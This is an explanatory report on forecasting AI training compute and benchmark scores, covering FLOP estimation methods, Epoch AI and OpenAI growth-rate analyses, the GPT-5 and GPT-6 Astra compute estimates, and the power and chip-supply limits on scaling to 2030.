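# Forecasting AI training compute and benchmark scores: which trends last and what limits them

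## What is being forecast, and how to read a growth trend

Quantitative forecasters of artificial intelligence take something that has been measured over several years and project it forward. They mostly use two measurements: compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and the model's score on a standard test, or benchmark. Forecasters favour these because the predictions can be checked. For example, a prediction about the size of the largest training run in 2028 can be compared with the actual figure.

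Two nonprofits keep most of the public data. Epoch AI, which volunteers started in 2021, tracks the resources that go into AI and the abilities that result. Its database covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California, rates models by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks they can complete (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

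### Training and how to count it

A modern AI model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets. The developer feeds in text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and a procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This long stage is called pretraining. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* simplifies the whole process to building a large computer, using it to train a predictor on a huge body of data, and then applying further techniques to bring out what the model can do.

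Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains a floating-point operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work done and is easy to confuse in print with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

A short rule gives the training compute of most language models:

C = 6ND

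Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats each time. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those active parameters.

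For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described a translation model with 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, where the computer reads a row without multiplying anything. Without them, the rule gives 6.8×10¹⁸. Either estimate is accurate enough for tracking a quantity that has grown many millions of times over.

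Companies often don't disclose N and D. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed the run achieves, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI's image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on processors with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

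Epoch AI gives each of these estimates a 90% range, which is a factor of three either way when the developer has published the details, ten when the estimate needs a shaky assumption, and about thirty when nearly everything is secondhand, as with GPT-4. For some models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It warns users to leave those models out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because their compute estimates already assume a link between the two.

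### Four quantities that go by the name of compute

Strictly, training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the final training run that produces a company's released model. Grok 4, from xAI, has the largest figure Epoch AI lists, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or some 70 million times that of the 2017 translation model. The largest run does not necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year over that period.

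A company's total compute is all the chips it owns or rents. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Because this unit measures speed, converting it to FLOP requires knowing how long the chips run. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 1.7 million of them at 40% utilization could perform about 5×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, ten times the Grok 4 training run. No company devotes all its chips to one run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran finished models for users, and the rest had to cover both experiments and training.

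Published growth rates for AI chips sometimes refer to the world's stock and sometimes to the flow of new chips into it. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running in data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise for years. Growth rates also depend on how capacity is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for plain computing speed. The faster-growing measure also includes memory and communication between chips.

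Finally, spending is measured in dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending and compute grow at different rates because chips improve. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year.

OpenAI's 2025 models show how much these quantities can diverge. Each whole-numbered GPT model had taken roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. New post-training methods could match a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, and OpenAI chose to apply them to a smaller model. The company's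 investment kept growing despite the smaller training run. Its fleet of chips more than quadrupled over the year, and its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

Such a split is possible because final runs take a small share of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, so the final run can shrink or grow severalfold while the budget barely changes. Anthropic looks like another case. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, according to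 company statements relayed by backslashN (2026) and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform*.

### Benchmarks and their ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer pieces of work. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right, so the score lies between 0 and 100%.

Training compute has no built-in maximum, so only outside limits, such as electricity or money, can end its growth. Benchmark scores, however, cannot exceed 100%, and a model that scores 20% can improve at most fivefold. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with gains slowing near the maximum. When the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

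Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. On one test of reproducing results, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no basis for a long trend line. Speech-recognition scores up to 2013 might have allowed a fair guess at speech recognition in 2015, but they gave no indication that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

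METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. This measure has no maximum. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. But METR's set of test tasks is finite, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The uncertainty range for its time horizon was 5 to 66 hours.

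### Reading a logarithmic plot

On an ordinary graph, a quantity that grows fivefold every year looks like a flat line followed by a spike. Forecasters therefore plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. A tenfold step is called an order of magnitude. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper one. If the line curves toward horizontal but still rises, the growth rate is falling, which is easy to mistake for no growth at all. Large differences can look small on this axis, since doubling compute moves the line up by only 0.3 of a tenfold step.

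Writers quote the slope of the line in three ways, and it helps to be able to move between them. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g

For g = 5, log₁₀ 5 is 0.70 and log₁₀ 2 is 0.30, so the quantity gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 5.2 months. The table applies the same formulas to several growth rates from Epoch AI.

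| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| World stock of AI chips, 2025 | about 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
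| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | about 1.7× | 16 months | 0.23 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 |

The conversions also help in judging errors. If compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate that is off by a factor of three misplaces a model on the trend line by about eight months, and a factor of thirty misplaces it by two years. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they compound. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth of training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over four years, the low end multiplies compute by 256 and the high end by 1,296, about a fivefold difference.

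### Extending a curve and modelling its causes

The simplest way to forecast is to extrapolate by fitting a straight line to past points on a logarithmic plot and extending it. This assumes that the causes of past growth will together keep producing the same growth rate, but it doesn't require knowing what they are.

A causal model breaks the quantity into parts and projects each one. For example, the compute of a training run depends on how many chips work in parallel, how long they run and how fast each one is, and a forecaster can consider how much further each of these can rise. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background study for a well-known scenario of AI development, applies this method to the world's stock of chips. It projects that chip efficiency will improve 1.35 times a year and chip production will grow 1.65 times. Together these give growth of about 2.25 times a year, which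 would take the world stock from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew faster than that in 2025, roughly threefold, so knowing the parts doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone still has to project each part, often by extending a trend line. But the breakdown helps a reader find the mistake, because chip efficiency and production can be checked separately. It can also show whether separate measurements agree. In the table, capital spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product is about 2.5, which matches the measured growth in the computing power of new chips. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and the periods differ somewhat, but it suggests that new capacity has grown mainly because of bigger budgets and secondarily because of better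 chips.

A trend that fits past data closely may still not continue, because curves with very different futures can pass through the same points. The early part of an S-curve, for example, looks almost the same as an exponential. The causes of a trend can also change. Epoch AI estimates that additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Over two years, the 2023 rate would multiply quarterly additions by 36, and the later rate by about 6. The hundredfold rule for GPT models was based on only three steps before GPT-5 broke it. Trends can also speed up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Sarma and colleagues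 therefore call for monitoring that can detect such breaks, in addition to methods that extrapolate the trend.

Some trends cannot last, for purely arithmetic reasons. In one illustration from Epoch AI, two companies hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80% of the total. Soon afterwards their holdings could no longer grow faster than the world total, even if their growth had been perfectly steady until then.

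## How training compute has grown since 2010

Every published growth rate for training compute is the slope of a line fitted to estimates for individual models, so its reliability depends on how accurately the compute for a single training run can be estimated.

### Checking one estimate against another

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute of several models both by counting operations and from the hardware. One was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. At 33% utilization, the hardware estimate is 5.0×10¹⁷ FLOP. The network needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. At six operations per step, as in the 6ND rule, and with 1.2 million images shown 90 times each, counting operations gives just under 5×10¹⁷ FLOP. For four other models, the two methods differed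 by 11% to 47%.

The two methods agreed so well because the developers had published the details. For GPT-4, only the hardware method is available, and its inputs are secondhand. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis and cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At one-third utilization, 95 days of training comes to 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists. The estimate has a thirtyfold error range because no one outside OpenAI can check it by counting operations.

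Compute estimates are also uncertain because chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits, and developers don't always say which number format they used. According to Epoch AI, that omission alone could change the estimate by a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one GPU. Epoch AI's database also counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so an 8-bit training run can be recorded as using twice the compute of a 16-bit run on the same chips for the same time.

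Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out when a growth rate is estimated from hundreds of models, but they matter far more when it depends on two or three famous ones.

### From tenfold to fivefold a year

The first widely cited growth rate came from the same OpenAI analysis, published in May 2018. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a late-2017 system for playing the board game Go, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, roughly the historical pace of computer chips, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period. An addendum with data going back to 1959 found that AI training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

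OpenAI said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Two months later, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. He was right that the pace would not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, a training run in March 2023 would have used about 8×10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used nearly 4,000 times less.

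Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied the question again in 2022, using more models and a longer period. They found that compute grew about 4x a year from 2010 to 2022. When they restricted their data to roughly the years OpenAI had covered, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's original result. OpenAI had therefore measured its period about right, but it was a mistake to expect that period to be typical.

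It was atypical partly because developers were catching up with hardware that already existed. According to OpenAI, most researchers used one to eight GPUs until 2014 and ten to a hundred until 2016, after which new methods let them spread a run over many more, a jump that is hard to repeat. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI suggested that growth slowed from around 2018 because runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, though it was not confident in this explanation.

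The other reason is that OpenAI's trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master learned by playing simulated games, and generating those games took most of their compute. Few other developers trained models this way. Epoch AI found that including the two systems makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. OpenAI's growth multiple implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4×10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5×10²⁰, some 200 times less. A gap of that size would arise if the newer figure counts only the updates to the network and leaves out the simulated games. On Epoch AI's current list, the largest model published before OpenAI's analysis is an image classifier, ResNeXt-101, at 8.7×10²¹ FLOP. From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, compute grew 5.8 times a year, about half OpenAI's rate.

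The 2024 update had three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 study, and it shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models are included. Models count as "notable" if they were highly cited, set a record, were historically important or had many users.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected large runs | 2012–2017 | about 11.5× | 3.4 months |
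| Epoch AI, 2022 | Notable models | 2010–2022 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that growth was catching up after a late start. Once the largest language models matched the largest AI systems of any kind, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, their growth slowed to about 5x a year, though the range on that figure is wide (3.1x to 7.3x). The training compute of individual companies' top models grew at similar rates, about 5x a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7x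 for Meta.

Epoch AI also tested whether these rates could have predicted later models. Starting from GPT-3, at 3×10²³ FLOP, growth of 4x a year gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and 5x gives 3×10²⁵. The estimate of GPT-4's actual compute lies between the two. This test is somewhat easier than a real forecast, because GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the rates. With only the data available before GPT-3, a forecaster would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Those rates give a range of 8×10²⁴ to 7×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which includes the estimate but spans a factor of nine after less than three years.

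Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 5x a year and a total increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020. At that rate, compute takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold. Growth from the start of 2020 would reach that level in autumn 2025, which suggests that the total includes little or no growth from 2026.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the three factors behind training compute, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, running time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Chip numbers account for about 41% of the growth, running time for 33% and chip speed for 27%, calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply.

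The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, while total compute for the same group grew 4.2x a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Better utilization may have contributed perhaps 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had utilization estimates.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, more efficient hardware increased training computation per unit of power 12-fold over ten years, and number formats with fewer bits increased it a further 8-fold. The gain from smaller formats has less room to continue, because with too few bits, the numbers become too coarse to train on.

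Training compute has grown through more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and the share from each has changed over time. Between AlexNet and GPT-4, the number of chips rose from 2 to about 25,000, the speed of each rose about 200-fold, and running time rose from five or six days to about 95. Together, these changes increased training compute by a factor of roughly 43 million. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that increase came from the number of chips and only about a sixth from longer runs. Since 2018, longer runs have contributed about a third. Running time is also the closest of the three to its limit, which Epoch AI expects developers to reach around 2027.

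### Why GPT-5 went the other way

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest exception to the pattern because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 would have cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the techniques behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training needed only $20 million of pretraining for similar performance. This saving is approximate and varies by benchmark.

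OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or trained a smaller model for much longer. Epoch AI argues that either option would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also needs tasks and data that people must design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since late 2023.

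Chips were scarce as well. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Such a run would have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

Both explanations imply that the dip would be temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Part of its argument was that post-training could be expanded with little extra compute only while it was small. By one estimate, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, so if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training would double the compute for the whole run, and further gains would again need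 large amounts of compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks could still hold GPT-6 back.

The prediction held. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run must therefore have been larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

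The largest training runs kept growing in the meantime because other companies continued to scale up. xAI's Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and used more than twice the estimated compute of GPT-4.5. A correct forecast of the largest run can therefore be of little use for predicting the compute of a particular company's next model.

### Has the trend held in 2026?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training compute grew 5x a year from then, it would reach about 8×10²⁷ FLOP by early December 2026. Growth of 4x or 6x a year, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth rate, would give 3.5×10²⁷ or 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP.

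No public estimate is close to the middle figure. In September 2026, fourteen months after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. At 5x a year, the record would have grown more than sixfold in that time.

OpenAI has disclosed how many chips it used to train GPT-6 Astra but not the total FLOP, which can be roughly estimated. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days but gives no source. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which peak at about 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 of them over 105 days at 40% utilization, the total is 9×10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.8×10²⁷ if OpenAI trained in 8-bit numbers. Infobae calculated its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion by multiplying the same chips and days by an hourly price, so it can't confirm the length of the run.

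The run may have been longer. *GPT 6*, an unsourced timeline on the website LifeArchitect, lists pretraining as running from about January to July 2026. Six months on the same chips would give 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision or 3.1×10²⁷ at 8-bit.

The table compares the estimates with a line that starts at GPT-4 and grows 5x a year. All the estimates except the last come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Value on the line (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate as share of line |
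|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 6.8×10²⁵ | 5.0×10²⁵ | 74% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.7×10²⁶ | 3.5×10²⁶ | 75% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4.9×10²⁶ | 2.1×10²⁶ | 43% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 8.8×10²⁶ | 5.0×10²⁶ | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.6×10²⁷ | 0.9–1.8×10²⁷, from Infobae's 90 to 120 days | 16–32% |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute record grew about 3.9x a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range. From GPT-4 to Astra, it grew 3.0x to 3.6x a year assuming Infobae's run length for Astra, and as much as 4.2x assuming a six-month run in 8-bit numbers. These rates depend heavily on the GPT-4 estimate. If that estimate is three times too high, the rate from GPT-4 to Astra would be about 37% higher, which would put most of the range at 4x or above.

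The only other public figure for a leading 2026 model is more speculative. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that model, quotes his guess and calls it roughly consistent with Epoch AI's longer trend. It is low compared with the trend of 5x per year from GPT-4, which had already reached 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP by January 2026.

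A larger undisclosed run may exist. The size of data centers makes one of 8×10²⁷ FLOP, about 380 times GPT-4's compute, unlikely so far, though not impossible. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) of Epoch AI calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could do just over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, so a run of 8×10²⁷ FLOP would have taken it about a year and a half. In September 2026, the largest site Epoch AI knew of had the computing power of some 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, it would need eleven months for the run in 16-bit numbers and about half that in 8-bit. By November, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could finish in five months or less. But most of the training for a model released by December would have had to happen before that much capacity was running.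 A company could also have joined several sites together, with some loss of efficiency.

Companies disclose too little to settle the matter. Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute estimates, which runs to September 2025, has no Claude model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and no general Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024). The only OpenAI models it lists after GPT-4.5 are the two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, so GPT-5 is missing. Apart from Grok 4, the 2025 entries after GPT-4.5 are mostly open models and models from Chinese companies, and these were much smaller than the largest models.

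Reasoning models have also made it riskier to infer compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI has done for some undisclosed runs. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outscored it on many tasks, so an estimate based on GPT-5's scores could easily be too high.

The same gap makes other forecasts hard to score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The table contains three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Many more may have crossed the threshold since, but no one can count them without figures from their developers. You's 2025 forecast that no new 10²⁷ pretraining run would appear until 2027 is also hard to score. Astra's total training compute may have passed that level, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of it was pretraining.

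The public evidence therefore supports growth of 5x a year for the largest language models from 2020 to 2025, and closer to 3x or 4x since GPT-4. The next run may still fall short of the 5x trend. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs are coming for OpenAI's next stage of training, though Infobae's account gives no start date. If they are the same kind of chip as Astra's and run for as long, they will supply 3.6×10²⁷ FLOP, or about 7×10²⁷ in 8-bit numbers. The 5x trend passed the higher figure in October 2026.

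## Electric power and chip supply

Epoch AI's August 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined whether training runs could physically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, a run in 2030 would use 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, in 2019, to GPT-4 was equally large. The report concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that electric power was the limit most likely to prevent it, followed by chip supply.

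### Four limits, one at a time

Epoch AI considered four limits separately: electric power, chip production, training data, and latency (the delay that builds up as chips wait for one another's results). For each, it estimated how much one developer could obtain in 2030 and calculated the largest training run that supply would allow. The tightest limit sets the feasible size.

Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a low, middle and high value and simulated many combinations. It also linked some inputs, so that when chip production grew quickly in a simulation, the power supply tended to as well, since heavy investment would probably go to both. The ranges below are 80% intervals and assume that a training run lasts two to nine months.

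| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Middle of the range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2×10²⁹ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 9×10²⁹ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 3×10³⁰ |
| Latency | | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | 2×10³¹ |

The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's published median. The other middle values are midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which only approximate medians. If the median for power is near its midpoint, the power estimate alone implies roughly even odds that a run as large as 2×10²⁹ FLOP is possible. Epoch AI made the stronger claim that such a run is "very likely possible", though it also described its supply estimates as conservative.

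### From gigawatts to FLOP

The conversion from power to compute works like the hardware method for estimating past runs, except that it starts from the electricity supply:

training compute = (power ÷ watts per chip) × speed per chip × utilization × running time

A 5 GW site could run 2.9 million H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 W, its share of the server and network roughly doubles that, and cooling and other building overhead add a fifth, for a total of about 1,700 W. Chips in 2030 should need less power for the same work. Epoch AI found that speed per watt had improved 28% a year since 2010, which compounds to about fourfold over six years. At that rate, a 5 GW site in 2030 could match the computing capacity of almost 12 million H100s.

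Each H100-equivalent peaks at about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI expected developers to train in 8-bit by 2030. At 40% utilization, the site would perform 9.4×10²¹ FLOP per second, or 2.4×10²⁹ FLOP over 300 days, which Epoch AI rounds to 2×10²⁹. A 100-day run, about as long as GPT-4's, would reach a third of that.

Epoch AI also estimated power demand by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by two and longer runs by three, or 24 altogether. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. If developers kept to 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

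### One campus or several

Epoch AI thought a single campus drawing 1 to 5 GW was likely by 2030, enough for a training run of 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. The low end was close to the up to 960 MW that an Amazon data center had contracted from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The high end came from press reports about a site that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning. Going much higher looked difficult because large industrial users such as aluminum smelters draw around 1 GW at most, and long-term contracts already tied up much of the output of the biggest US power plants. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, had only 5 GW for nearly 300 data centers.

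A developer can get around a local power shortage by splitting a training run between campuses on different grids. Each campus processes part of a batch of training data, and the campuses then exchange their adjustments to the model. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center, though it didn't disclose how far apart they were. Epoch AI expected the links between campuses to be fast enough for runs of 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP by 2030, so power would usually limit a run before the links did.

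To estimate the power available to such a network, Epoch AI started with all US data centers, which had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and would have about 90 GW by 2030 if they grew 15% a year. Uses outside AI, such as internet services and cloud computing, took about 37 GW and would need about 60 GW by 2030 at 8% annual growth. That left 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of this power and could put 80% of its share into one training run, or 8 GW.

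The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it changes a lot when the growth rates change. About 12 GW would remain for AI if total capacity grew 10% a year, and about 130 GW if it grew 30%. With the same company shares of AI capacity, one training run could then draw from about 3 GW to about 35 GW. Uncertainty about the other inputs widens the range to 2–45 GW.

Epoch AI assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Developers could afford more, since power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030 even if they funded new gas plants themselves. But it was uncertain whether they could get permits, transmission lines and grid connections in time.

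### Wafers, packaging and memory

Factories make AI chips in batches on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, gets about 28 H100s from each wafer. The 2 million H100s expected for 2024 needed about 71,000 wafers, only 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Epoch AI concluded that wafers were unlikely to be the main constraint.

The shortages were in packaging and memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a planned 35,000 a month by the end of 2024, and it intended to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Memory was nearly sold out until 2026, and forecasters expected production to grow 45 to 60% a year. From these figures, Epoch AI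 projected that the number of processors would grow 30 to 100% a year. It also expected new chips to become 44% faster each year. Multiplying these rates gives an annual output of computing power 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's.

A single training run can use only part of the world's AI chips. At the start of 2024, the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and Google, the largest holder, had about a third. To estimate the share of a company's chips used for training, Epoch AI assumed that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, training then takes 80% of the chips. Multiplying this by Google's share gives 26% of the world's chips for one run, with a range of 16 to 40%.

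Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run, enough to perform 9×10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months. With the efficiency gains it assumed for 2030, those chips would draw about 43 GW. That is near the top of its range for available power, so the typical chip supply in its model would need more power than the typical power supply could provide.

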